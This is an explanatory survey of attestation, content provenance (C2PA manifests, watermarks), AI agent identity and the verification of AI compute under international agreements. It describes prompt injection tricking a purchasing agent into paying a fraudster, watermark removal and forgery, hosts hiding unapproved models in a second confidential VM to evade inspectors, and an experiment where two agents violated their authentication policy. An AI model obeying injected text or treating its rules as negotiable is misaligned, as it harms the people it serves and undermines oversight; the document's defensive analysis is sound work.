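| Sable | Mathematics and the proof software | 41 to 50 times the computation | Leaks the weights over time |
| FlashProve | Mathematics and the proof software | 70 to 95 times the computation | Any customer can check |
| Path checks (Anchuri and colleagues) | Experiments on how models differ | Milliseconds | Reveals some weights |
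| Attestation with sampled proofs | The chip between checks, and the penalty | Attestation plus a share of the proofs | Works if the proofs hide the weights |

The developer of a closed model could let an independent auditor rerun a sample of answers, but the auditor would need the weights. If the developer insisted on keeping the weights inside a TEE, the hospital would again have to trust a chip, though perhaps one in a building that the auditor controls. Only a zero-knowledge proof lets the hospital check the answer without trusting either a chip or an auditor.

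Even then, as with an attested weights hash, the hospital would want a test result tied to the same commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* recommends that a company publish evidence of the model's performance alongside the commitment but present the two as separate claims, because "a commitment does not establish quality".

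## Does the proof survive when the output is copied or edited?

Suppose the hospital wants to reuse the doctor's paragraph in a leaflet for patients. The attestation record covers the exact text, so the paragraph no longer matches if someone changes one word, or even if a word processor harmlessly replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones. Nobody can tell from the failed match alone whether an editor changed the punctuation or the dose.

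A screenshot of the output has no signature. A reader who also had the record could type out the words, hash them and compare the result with the record, but few would bother. A provider could make quotations easier to check by hashing each sentence separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets one signature cover all of them. A reader could then verify a single quoted sentence, but couldn't tell whether the quotation left out an important sentence next to it.

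For pictures, audio and video, software that follows an industry standard attaches a signed record to the file and adds to the record with each edit. Social media platforms often discard this record. A watermark is harder to lose, but it contains less information and can be forged.

### A record that travels with the file

The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. According to C2PA's news page, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. The coalition calls its signed records "manifests", or "Content Credentials" when addressing the public.

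In C2PA's specification, a manifest begins with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as how it was made. A digitally signed claim lists these assertions. One assertion contains a hash of the file's content, which ties the manifest to that file. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must also record whether the tool created new content, for example with a generative model, or opened existing content for editing.

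Suppose an AI image generator draws an inhaler for the leaflet, and a designer then crops the picture and adds a caption. The file would contain two manifests.

| | Image generator's manifest | Design program's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Created by a generative model | Opened, cropped, caption added |
| Earlier record | None | The image generator's manifest |
| Hash | The original picture | The cropped picture with its caption |
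| Signer | The AI company | The design program's maker |

Verification software compares the picture with the hash in the newer manifest. The older hash matches a version that the file no longer contains, so the reader has to trust the design program's account of the changes. If the designer had used a program that ignores the standard, the original manifest would have disappeared or stopped matching the picture.

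A matching hash may not cover the whole file, because the standard lets signers exclude some parts, including conventional metadata. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, calls this "weak file integrity" and argues that software that checks the file should detect a change to any bit.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard extended it to plain text documents, so the doctor's paragraph could have a manifest too. The manifest would help someone who received the original file, but not someone who received two sentences pasted into an email.

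### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows which key holder signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity and keeps a list of approved certificate issuers. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology can do, which could lead policymakers and the public to trust it too much.

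If the AI company drew the inhaler with a cheaper model than the hospital had paid for, it could still produce a valid signature on the picture with its usual key. An attestation that covered the weights would reveal the substitution.

Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) study these methods in *Media Integrity and Authentication* and place the most confidence in manifests that a company creates and signs in its own data center, mainly because the administrators there "are motivated and can be trusted" to run the service properly. This is reasonable for a newspaper reader who wants to know whether a picture came from Microsoft's image generator, but it doesn't help a hospital that doesn't trust the company.

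An older proposal, C2PA's *Attestation in the C2PA Framework*, describes two ways to narrow this gap. With explicit attestation, the manifest includes a hardware quote that covers the claim, much as the earlier quote covers the doctor's paragraph, and the reader can check it directly. With implicit attestation, the software signs as usual, but with a key that only approved software on an approved device can use. This is simpler to check, but the reader has to trust that whoever certified the key examined the device first. One of the proposal's examples is an image-recognition model that runs in a protected environment and signs its results.

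### Keys inside phones and cameras

Google's Pixel 10 phones use something close to implicit attestation for photographs. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that the phone creates each signing key inside a security chip. Before certifying the key, Google checks hardware-backed evidence that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, and that the request came from a registered app. Each key signs only one photo, so nobody can use the keys to link a person's pictures.

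C2PA also runs a program that assesses the security of products that sign content. The program has two assurance levels, and the signing certificate records which one applies, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The Pixel camera app reached the higher level.

A camera's owner, like an AI company that owns its servers, physically controls the device that signs. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that manufacturers need to build secure enclaves into the hardware. They consider the problem fairly tractable on current phones but especially hard on PCs, where the owner can modify or replace almost any program.

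Nikon's experience supports their concern. In August 2025 the company released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photos under the standard. Photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign images it shouldn't. Nikon confirmed a technical issue on September 4 and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports.

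Revocation works only if verification software checks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some verification sites continued to accept the false images. Revoking everything also hurts honest photographers, because their pictures' signatures look the same as those on the false ones.

### What platforms do with the record

Most people see pictures on social media, where the record often doesn't survive the upload. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance marker to eight major platforms, and all eight removed the marker, according to the text of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open.

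Larger tests have measured how often platforms label AI content. For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169, about a third. Some months later, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of theirs, YouTube roughly half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

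A platform can keep the data without showing a label, so those figures don't measure how often platforms strip it. Some outputs may also never have carried the data. Indicator found that Meta's own generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

A missing record is therefore weak evidence about an image's origin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". OpenAI's tool for checking whether an image came from its products likewise draws no conclusion when it finds neither a manifest nor a watermark, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance*.

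Ordinary viewers may be less careful. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that when only AI content has labels, people wrongly assume that everything else is real. On a platform that labels 15 of 105 AI images, that assumption would often mislead them.

### Marks inside the content

The generator hides a watermark in the pixels, sound or words themselves, so the watermark doesn't depend on the platform keeping a separate record. Like attestation, watermarking needs the generator's cooperation, but its detector works from the content and can make mistakes, as a classifier can.

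One common design for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step. The model then favors one half slightly. Someone with the key can count the favored tokens in a finished text. If k of n tokens are favored, the score is

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce.

Suppose the doctor's paragraph has 300 tokens and 200 of them are favored. An unmarked paragraph of that length would have about 150, so z is 5.8, which is very strong evidence of the watermark. If an editor rewrites half of the paragraph, the count falls to about 175 and z to 2.9. A 30-token extract from the original might contain 20 favored tokens, for a z of 1.8. About one in 20 unmarked extracts of that length would contain at least as many. The watermark can therefore survive some editing of a long text, but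 it is of little use for a sentence or two.

Similarly, Young and colleagues describe text watermarks in general as vulnerable to paraphrasing and less accurate on short passages. Watermarks in pictures and audio usually survive routine processing, but not always a determined attack. Young and colleagues cite 2025 research that removed these watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and a November 2025 study in which AI image editing defeated watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortions.

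A novice can easily remove a visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, but an invisible one may remain. NewsGuard showed Google's Gemini five images that Gemini had generated, after their watermarks had been removed. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated, presumably because only the visible watermarks were gone. Five images are too few to estimate how often Gemini would succeed.

Young and colleagues warn that someone who learns how a watermark works can also add it to content that the generator never made. A real photograph could then appear synthetic, or a company could be blamed for an offensive picture. Giving the public a detector makes this easier, because attackers can learn from its results. The study therefore recommends that companies add extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before releasing a detector.

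Even a genuine watermark does little to help the hospital detect model substitution, because the AI company controls the mark and could put the same one on answers from a cheaper model.

### Combining the signals

Young and colleagues also examined what happens when a company attaches a manifest to each file, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a "soft" hash, which stays the same after small changes to a picture, unlike a cryptographic hash.

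Of the 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks, 20 gave high confidence. All 20 required either a valid manifest that matched the file's content or a watermark that led to a stored copy of the manifest whose hash matched the file. The combinations aren't equally common and most files still have no manifest, so these counts don't show what share of online pictures can be verified.

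So the watermark can restore a record that a platform has stripped, as long as the picture is unchanged. If the platform also compressed the picture, the cryptographic hash no longer matches, but the watermark can still lead to the signed original, which a person can compare with the copy. Fingerprints can also help find an original, but different pictures sometimes have the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend them for manual investigations and not for automatic public verdicts.

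The hospital could do something similar without a watermark by keeping the attested answer and printing its record number beside the edited version in the leaflet. A pharmacist who looked up the number would see exactly what the editor had changed.

An accurate record can also mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from a real photograph, the manifest will correctly record an AI edit, but a website that displays only "AI-modified" could lead viewers to think the whole scene is fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing where the edit occurred and, when possible, including a small copy of the original.

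### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for systems placed on the market from that date. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave older systems until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

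The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on June 10. One part covers marking by companies that provide AI systems. The other covers labeling by organizations that use these systems to publish deepfakes or text on matters of public interest, as Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have assessed the code as adequate, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*.

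California also postponed the start of its law, from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to the text of the amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. AI providers must now include a hidden disclosure with their name, the system's version and the creation date, and offer a public tool for detecting content from their systems. The law covers images, video and audio, according to the National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026), so it would apply to the picture of the inhaler but not to the doctor's paragraph.

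| Date | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of new AI systems in the EU | Mark output in a machine-readable format |
| August 2, 2026 | AI providers under California's law | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a detection tool |
| December 2, 2026 | Providers of older AI systems in the EU | Mark output in a machine-readable format |
| January 1, 2027 | Large online platforms under California's law | Detect provenance data, show it to users and, where feasible, keep it |
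| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras and recorders for sale in California | Let users add provenance data |

The 2027 rule could reduce stripping, but Young and colleagues worry that platforms may also have to show unsigned metadata, which anyone can alter. They also object to California's demand that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. They think no current method meets that standard against a sophisticated attacker.

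Neither law requires hardware attestation, nor does the EU's code, which is voluntary. Both laws mainly address whether AI made something, so a company that swaps in a cheaper model can still truthfully mark the result as AI-generated. California's version field comes closer to identifying the model, but the company fills it in, and a customer can't tell from the disclosure alone whether it is correct. A hospital that wants hardware evidence of which model answered has to ask for it in its contract.

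## Can attestation show which AI agent one is dealing with?

An AI agent can spend money, so anyone who receives a request from one has to decide whether to carry it out. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent asks a bank to pay a drug supplier $4,000. The bank might want to know who holds the key that signed the request, whom the agent acts for, which model and code it runs, and what it is allowed to do. Login credentials can establish all of these except the model and code, which require attestation. Even if everything checks out, the hospital may not want the payment, because someone may have tricked the agent.

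### What a login settles

The agent signs its request together with a fresh random number from the bank, and the bank checks the signature against the public key it has on file. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the agent's key, but not which program used it, since anyone who copied the key could sign too.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave their agents their own identities, while 45.6% had them use shared keys. If the purchasing agent shared a key with the hospital's payroll software, the bank couldn't tell the two apart.

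The agent can show whom it acts for by presenting an access token (unrelated to the tokens that a model writes). Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, an account holder grants a program limited access, and the program receives a token as proof. The OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, has proposed a version of this token that names the account holder and the agent separately. The bank's records would then show that an agent made the request and that the hospital had authorized it.

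This works for one handover. But if the purchasing agent passes the job to a payment company's agent, which passes it to another, no deployed protocol lets the bank trace the authority back to the hospital, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Each handover should also narrow the permissions, so that an agent with a $5,000 limit can't give the next agent a $10,000 limit, but services have no shared way to compare permissions along the chain.

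The token can also state what the agent may do, such as pay listed suppliers up to $5,000. The bank controls the money, so it can enforce that limit without knowing anything about the agent's software.

| Claim | What the bank checks | Needs attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | A signature over the request and a fresh number | No |
| For whom the agent acts | An access token naming the hospital and the agent | No |
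| Which model and code it runs | Measurements of the code, weights and instructions | Yes |
| What it may do | The limits in the token and the bank's own rules | No |

An agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* Attestation can close this gap if the agent creates its signing key inside the protected machine and the attestation quote covers that key. Otherwise a relay attack is possible.

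### Identifiers that describe the agent

Several proposals would let an agent carry a description of itself, and many of them rely on two web standards. A decentralized identifier is a name that an agent's owner can create without a central registry and that links to a public record of the agent's keys. A verifiable credential is a statement about the agent, signed by an organization that the reader trusts.

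Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *AgentDID*. The hospital would register the purchasing agent's identifier on a blockchain and ask an issuer for credentials. The issuer sends a new prompt to check the model and looks for that model's watermark in the reply. It sends test queries to check the agent's tools. It can also run a standard benchmark and put the score in the credential. When the agent later contacts the bank, it presents its credentials, signed together with the bank's random number.

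Credentials describe the past, so the bank can also test how the agent is working now. It might ask the agent to summarize a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. Passing would show that the agent is online and its tools work. The two sides can also compare hashes of their conversation so far to check whether the agent has lost part of it. The team tried the system on an Ethereum test network, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees.

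AgentDID does not use hardware attestation. The watermark shows that the right model wrote one reply on the day of the test. If the hospital switched to a cheaper model a week later, the credential would stay valid until it expired. The security proof also assumes that issuers do their job correctly.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends including a hash of the model's core parameters and the software version in the identifier's record, so that a changed model would no longer match the agent's identity. But anyone can copy a hash into a record, so the bank still needs attestation to learn whether the running model matches it.

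A model hash also can't distinguish one agent from another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that many agents from the same release may have the same hash, and that copying a model doesn't give the copier another agent's key. The bank therefore needs the key to identify the agent and the hash to identify its model.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) tries to merge them by computing a neural network's weights from the agent's private key. The Solana blockchain checks that the weights match the key every time the agent's state changes, so nobody can substitute another network unnoticed. The hospital presumably couldn't do this with Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights come from expensive training and are the same for everyone who downloads them.

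Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much such checks help. In their design, the hospital's identity token for the agent lists the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the instructions. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the bank compares that report with the token. As of October 2026, they had found no open-source tool that let a receiving organization make this comparison.

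A simulation tested the checks against 14 kinds of attack, using five language models and running most attacks 75 times. Some attacks failed even without any checks because the model refused to cooperate.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone tampers with a tool | 79% | 100% |
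| Another organization's agent orders a forbidden change | 15% | 71% |
| Hostile instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% |

The swapped model performed its task normally, so its behavior did not reveal the swap. The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulation compared the values inside a single program, where a correctly written comparison should always work. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the report comes from the agent's own host, and a compromised host can falsify it. A bank that suspects the host would need a report from a TEE.

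### Attested records of what the agent did

If the hospital later disputes the $4,000 payment, the bank will need a record of the action as well as the agent's identity. Sokolov proposes linking the two. The agent's software would keep a signed log of what the agent did, who authorized it and what happened. The hardware would then sign a quote that covers the outcome, much as the earlier quote covers the doctor's paragraph.

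A reviewer gets two verdicts, one on whether the log shows valid authorization and one on whether the machine was in the expected state. A payment might be "Authorised" but "Contested", meaning that the log shows valid authorization but the hardware recorded a different model from the one expected.

Sokolov ran the test on the software imitation of a TPM described earlier, using an invented log entry, a placeholder instead of a real model's hash, and a minimal verifier that didn't check the manufacturer's certificates. The log entry was always authorized, so the test covered only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts. The verifier rejected a false outcome attached to a genuine quote.

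Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a more ambitious research design, the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU. Each tool call, model query and network request must pass a policy check. The platform logs a token that links each output to the agent's attested identity, its input and the policy decision. The bank could then trace the payment request to the data that prompted it.

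### Standards and signed web requests

Standards bodies have made more progress on logins than on attesting agents. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether agents' identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and how to enforce this. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has also begun a blog series, whose second post is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), from late October.

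An IETF draft that individuals submitted to a working group treats an agent like any other running program. Before the agent gets a short-lived certificate, a service on its machine checks properties such as the hash of the agent's container image. This resembles attestation, but the certificate identifies the container, not the model's weights or instructions. Otsuka and colleagues note that the draft's security section still read "TODO Security" in April 2026. They add that the company Block already uses the underlying login technology in production.

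The OpenID Foundation has a standard that suits the bank's problem well. When an agent sends a request, the identity service asks a person to approve it on a separate device. The hospital's finance officer could confirm the $4,000 on a phone hours after last speaking to the agent. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't keep up with agents that act thousands of times a day, but a hospital makes few enough large payments for a person to approve each one.

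Web agents can also sign part of each request they send to a website, using an emerging mechanism called Web Bot Auth. The signature is harder to fake than the name a browser reports. ChatGPT Agent already sends signature headers, as Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) observed in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. A signature identifies whoever holds the key, perhaps the company that runs the agent, but not the model or the customer. Signing is also voluntary, so a missing signature does little to show that a request didn't come from an agent.

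### Recognizing agents by their behavior

A website that receives no signature can still look at how the visitor behaves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified the agents and the humans almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. One that used only browser features scored 0.82, because several agents shared the same browser setup. One obvious difference in behavior was that ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when it reported running on a Mac. Bot detection from Cloudflare, which protects many websites, caught one of the seven agents.

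Other studies found similar accuracy. Fayolle and colleagues combined network and browser features to distinguish agents, older automation tools and humans with 99.3% accuracy. Settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, reached 100% with six agents in a small controlled setup, but their F1 score was just above 60% after only three requests.

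These classifiers mostly recognize products. Recognizing the model inside a product is harder, as Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found in *Known By Their Actions*. They connected 14 models to the same browser-control software and tried to identify each from its clicks and timing. F1 scores ranged from about 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But a classifier trained with one kind of control software did little better than chance on another. Training on both raised the score to between 74% and 81%. Models missing from the training data were hard to recognize as unknown.

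Behavior therefore works well for detecting whether a known browsing agent is visiting a website. It is much less useful to the bank. A payment request sent directly from one program to another involves no typing or scrolling. Even on the bank's website, a thief with the hospital's password and the same agent product would probably look much like the hospital's own agent.

### When every check passes

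Two agents with the same weights can act very differently. The hospital might tell its copy of Qwen3.8-27B to find the cheapest licensed supplier, while a dishonest contractor tells another copy to favor a supplier that pays him a commission. Both copies have the same weights hash, but a hash of the instructions would expose the difference if the hospital had registered the correct instructions. Nguyen and Husain's results suggest that this check is worth having. But an agent also acts on its memory and the documents it has read, which change all the time, so the bank can't keep a list of approved values for them.

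A harder problem is prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or document misleads an agent. Suppose a fraudster posts a false notice on a web page saying that the supplier has changed its bank account. The purchasing agent reads it and asks the bank to pay the fraudster. The key, access token, code, weights and instructions are all genuine, so the attestation is valid. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same situation, in which every cryptographic check passes while the agent carries out an adversary's instructions.

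In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, all the checks together made practically no difference to prompt injection, but the choice of model mattered a lot. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time. The five were mostly small, older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so current rates may differ. Still, such differences give the bank a reason to care which model an agent runs. It could require one that has done well on an independent test of resistance to hostile text, and use attestation to check that the agent runs it.

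Limits outside the model offer more reliable protection. If the bank pays only accounts that the hospital's staff have approved, a payment to the fraudster's account will fail however convincing the notice was. Ordinary code has to enforce such limits. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but agreed to do so in only one direction, against their stated policy. The experimenters thought the language models had treated the rule as negotiable.

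Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest measuring an agent's tools when a session starts, so the bank would know that the agent has no others. They warn that harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. A hospital can reasonably use one tool that reads patients' records and another that sends email, but together they can leak the records.

The purchasing agent may also call a model on somebody else's server. If the hospital's agent runs in a TEE but sends its questions to GPT-6.2 Astra, the quote covers the agent's code but not the model. Jin and colleagues' attested safety filter had the same gap. The measured code can require an encrypted connection to OpenAI's own address, which would show the bank which company answered. The bank would still have to trust OpenAI about which model produced the answer.

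An agent's attestation can show which model it uses only if the model's server also attests and the agent's measured code checks that evidence before using an answer. The best-known closed models still seem to come without attestation that customers can check, so a bank that required it would turn away most agents built on them.

### Who gets shut out

Suppose a small pharmacy runs its own agent on an office computer, using an open-weight model and slightly modified code. If its bank accepts only attested agents from an approved list, it will reject the pharmacy's agent even though the pharmacy is honest. The computer may lack a suitable TEE, and nobody has approved the measurement of the modified code. Better hardware wouldn't fully solve this. An owner with physical access can forge some kinds of attestation, so the bank has reason to discount a quote from the pharmacy's own machine.

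Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict credential requirements favor organizations with more resources, not those that are more trustworthy. Large companies have staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and open-source projects usually don't. Those shut out tend to keep using agents without official credentials. Employees, for example, move their agents to channels that nobody monitors, which leaves the organization less safe than before.

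One answer is to demand strong evidence only where the risk justifies it, which Otsuka and colleagues list as a research topic. For ordinary orders, the bank could accept the pharmacy's key, a low spending limit and phone confirmation. If a person approves each payment, the bank has little need to know which model chose the supplier. Attestation makes more sense for an agent that moves large sums without approval.

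Attestation could also compromise anonymity. The bank has to know its customers, but a supplier doesn't need to know which hospital is comparing prices on its website. If every visit included an attestation quote traceable to one chip, website operators could pool their records and track the hospital's agent across their sites.

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a partial solution in 2004, called direct anonymous attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for the TPM. Each chip holds a secret number, which an issuer certifies without learning it. To attest, the chip gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a certified secret. This shows the website that a genuine chip signed the measurements, without revealing which chip.

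A website may still need to recognize a returning visitor, for example to stop one machine from posing as a thousand customers. The scheme allows for this with a pseudonym. The website's name determines a number g, and the chip sends

N = gᶠ

calculated in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work back from N to f. The chip also proves that it used its certified secret. The supplier sees the same N each time the hospital's agent returns. Another website has a different g and so sees a different N, and the two sites can't tell that both came from one chip.

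This protects the chip's identity, but the measurements are still visible, so an agent with unusual code is recognizable by its hash. A network address or an access token can also identify the hospital. Otsuka and colleagues add that zero-knowledge proofs conceal what a credential contains but not the pattern of checks, which can reveal when an agent was active and with whom it dealt. The scheme also does not help the pharmacy if its computer has no certified chip.

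Anonymity also makes stolen keys harder to deal with. The endorsements that tie a server to a guarded building depend on the chip's identity number, which direct anonymous attestation hides. A cloud company could instead act as the issuer and certify only the machines in its own buildings, which would show that the agent runs in one of those buildings without revealing the machine. But if someone stole a chip's secret, websites could reject it only after obtaining the secret itself or noticing that one pseudonym was used unusually often. The bank has little reason to accept that risk for a $4,000 payment, but a supplier might accept it when showing its price list.

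## Could governments use attestation to verify which AI is running?

Unlike a hospital or bank checking an output or request it has received, a government enforcing a rule on AI has to check machines whose outputs it never sees. Attestation could let the government confirm which models a cooperative company runs, and with what safeguards, without reading users' messages or obtaining the weights. But attestation can't yet assure one country that another is running only what it has attested to.

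Suppose two countries agree that large data centers will run only AI models that have passed a joint safety test. One country declares a data center with 10,000 GPUs, and the other sends inspectors. The host won't let the inspectors copy its models or read its citizens' conversations, but its machines could send them attestation quotes.

Phones already do something similar when they check WhatsApp's or Apple's servers. In June 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, Gloria Z argued that governments could build on these commercial systems. Companies have a financial reason to make them work, which they would not have for a system that served only inspectors. Outsiders could use the same checks to verify that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

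### Accurate, compliant and complete

Under this approach, the host declares each job its machines run. A declaration might state that a certain server ran a certain model on a certain input at 14:07 and produced a certain output, with hashes in place of the model and the data. Gloria Z sets three requirements for such declarations. They must be accurate, so the host can't name an approved model while running another, or hide other work by overstating how much computing a job needed. The declared jobs must follow the agreed policy. And the declarations must be complete, accounting for nearly all the computing the host could do.

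Attestation works well for the accuracy test, because the declaration is almost the same as the signed record for the doctor's paragraph. It also helps with policy, because the measured program can contain the rule. The program could pass every question and answer through a safety filter and regularly add a summary of its work to a public log. If the filter flagged a conversation, the program could send it to another protected system for a decision. To enforce an age limit, the program could accept a zero-knowledge proof from an outside identity checker, so nobody would have to link a name to a chat. Inspectors would still have to study the code and test the filter, for the same reasons a hospital would.

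The plan fails because attesting one virtual machine doesn't reveal what else is running on the same hardware. The software that manages a server's virtual machines can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the attested one, load an unapproved model and leave out the filter. The isolation between the two machines, which protects users' data, also hides the undeclared work, and every quote from the attested machine remains valid. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan".

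### How much damage could 1% do?

Suppose the host declares 99% of its computing and hides the rest. If each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden 1% performs 10¹⁷. The time it needs to reach 10²⁴ operations is

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The 10²⁴ figure comes from a draft international agreement by MIRI researchers, which would ban training a model with more operations than that. Other proposals and laws set different limits, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects several of them. The same calculation gives very different results for these limits.

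| Training operations | Where the limit comes from | Time needed by the hidden 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft, where monitoring starts | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft, where the ban starts | 116 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, where extra duties start | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in two other proposals | 317 years |

These times assume that the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the same work would take two and a half times as long.

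By the same calculation, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of this data center's capacity to be sure that it stayed below 10²⁴ operations for a year. For a data center with 100,000 GPUs, the figure would be 99.97%. Chips sit idle and jobs crash in any data center, so even an honest host would probably leave more capacity unexplained than these margins allow.

If the agreement restricts which models may run, as in this example, the host could break it on the first day, without waiting 116 days. One percent of the data center is 100 GPUs. A model with 405 billion weights needs at least nine 94 GB GPUs, so the hidden share could run about eleven copies of a banned model that size.

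### Checks from outside the chip

Gloria Z suggests several ways to narrow the gap. Inspectors could meter the data center's electricity and network traffic, since training and inference produce different patterns. They could also require a GPU, without warning, to quickly run a calculation that uses the declared weights. A GPU with a different model in its memory could not load the declared one in time. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of declared jobs. Counters inside the chip could record how much work it does, but researchers have shown that such counters can leak secrets from protected machines.

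*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organizes checks like these into six layers. This working paper for RAND, an American policy research organization, draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed certificates of each job | Untrusted suppliers and a poor security record |
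| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Nobody has shown that the analysis works |
| Power and other sensors | Estimates of the total work done | Needs a trusted cluster to rerun jobs |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Independent evidence | Hard for others to verify |

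Attestation belongs to the layer of security features in the chip, and Baker and colleagues would use it for more than Gloria Z does. They propose permanently restricting each AI chip so that it starts only with approved system software. That software would issue a certificate for every job, which the operator could not skip or delete. This would close the gap left by the second virtual machine, because the control would run beneath both machines. The design is only an outline, and the software would still have to recognize a banned model whose owner had disguised its weights.

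The team also doubts that current AI chips, or the next generation, are secure enough. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

The external layers avoid that expense because inspectors could add taps and sensors to existing data centers. Undeclared work would make declared jobs look unusually slow, or make the chips use more power than those jobs require. To confirm that a declared job was real, inspectors would rerun parts of it on a separate cluster. They would supply and guard the chips there so that the host couldn't rig the test, and the host would control what information left the building so that the inspectors couldn't steal the model.

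Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance alone. Using several would help because a host trying to cheat will choose the weakest check, so the whole system is about as strong as that check. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs could start fairly soon. Hosts could probably circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done.

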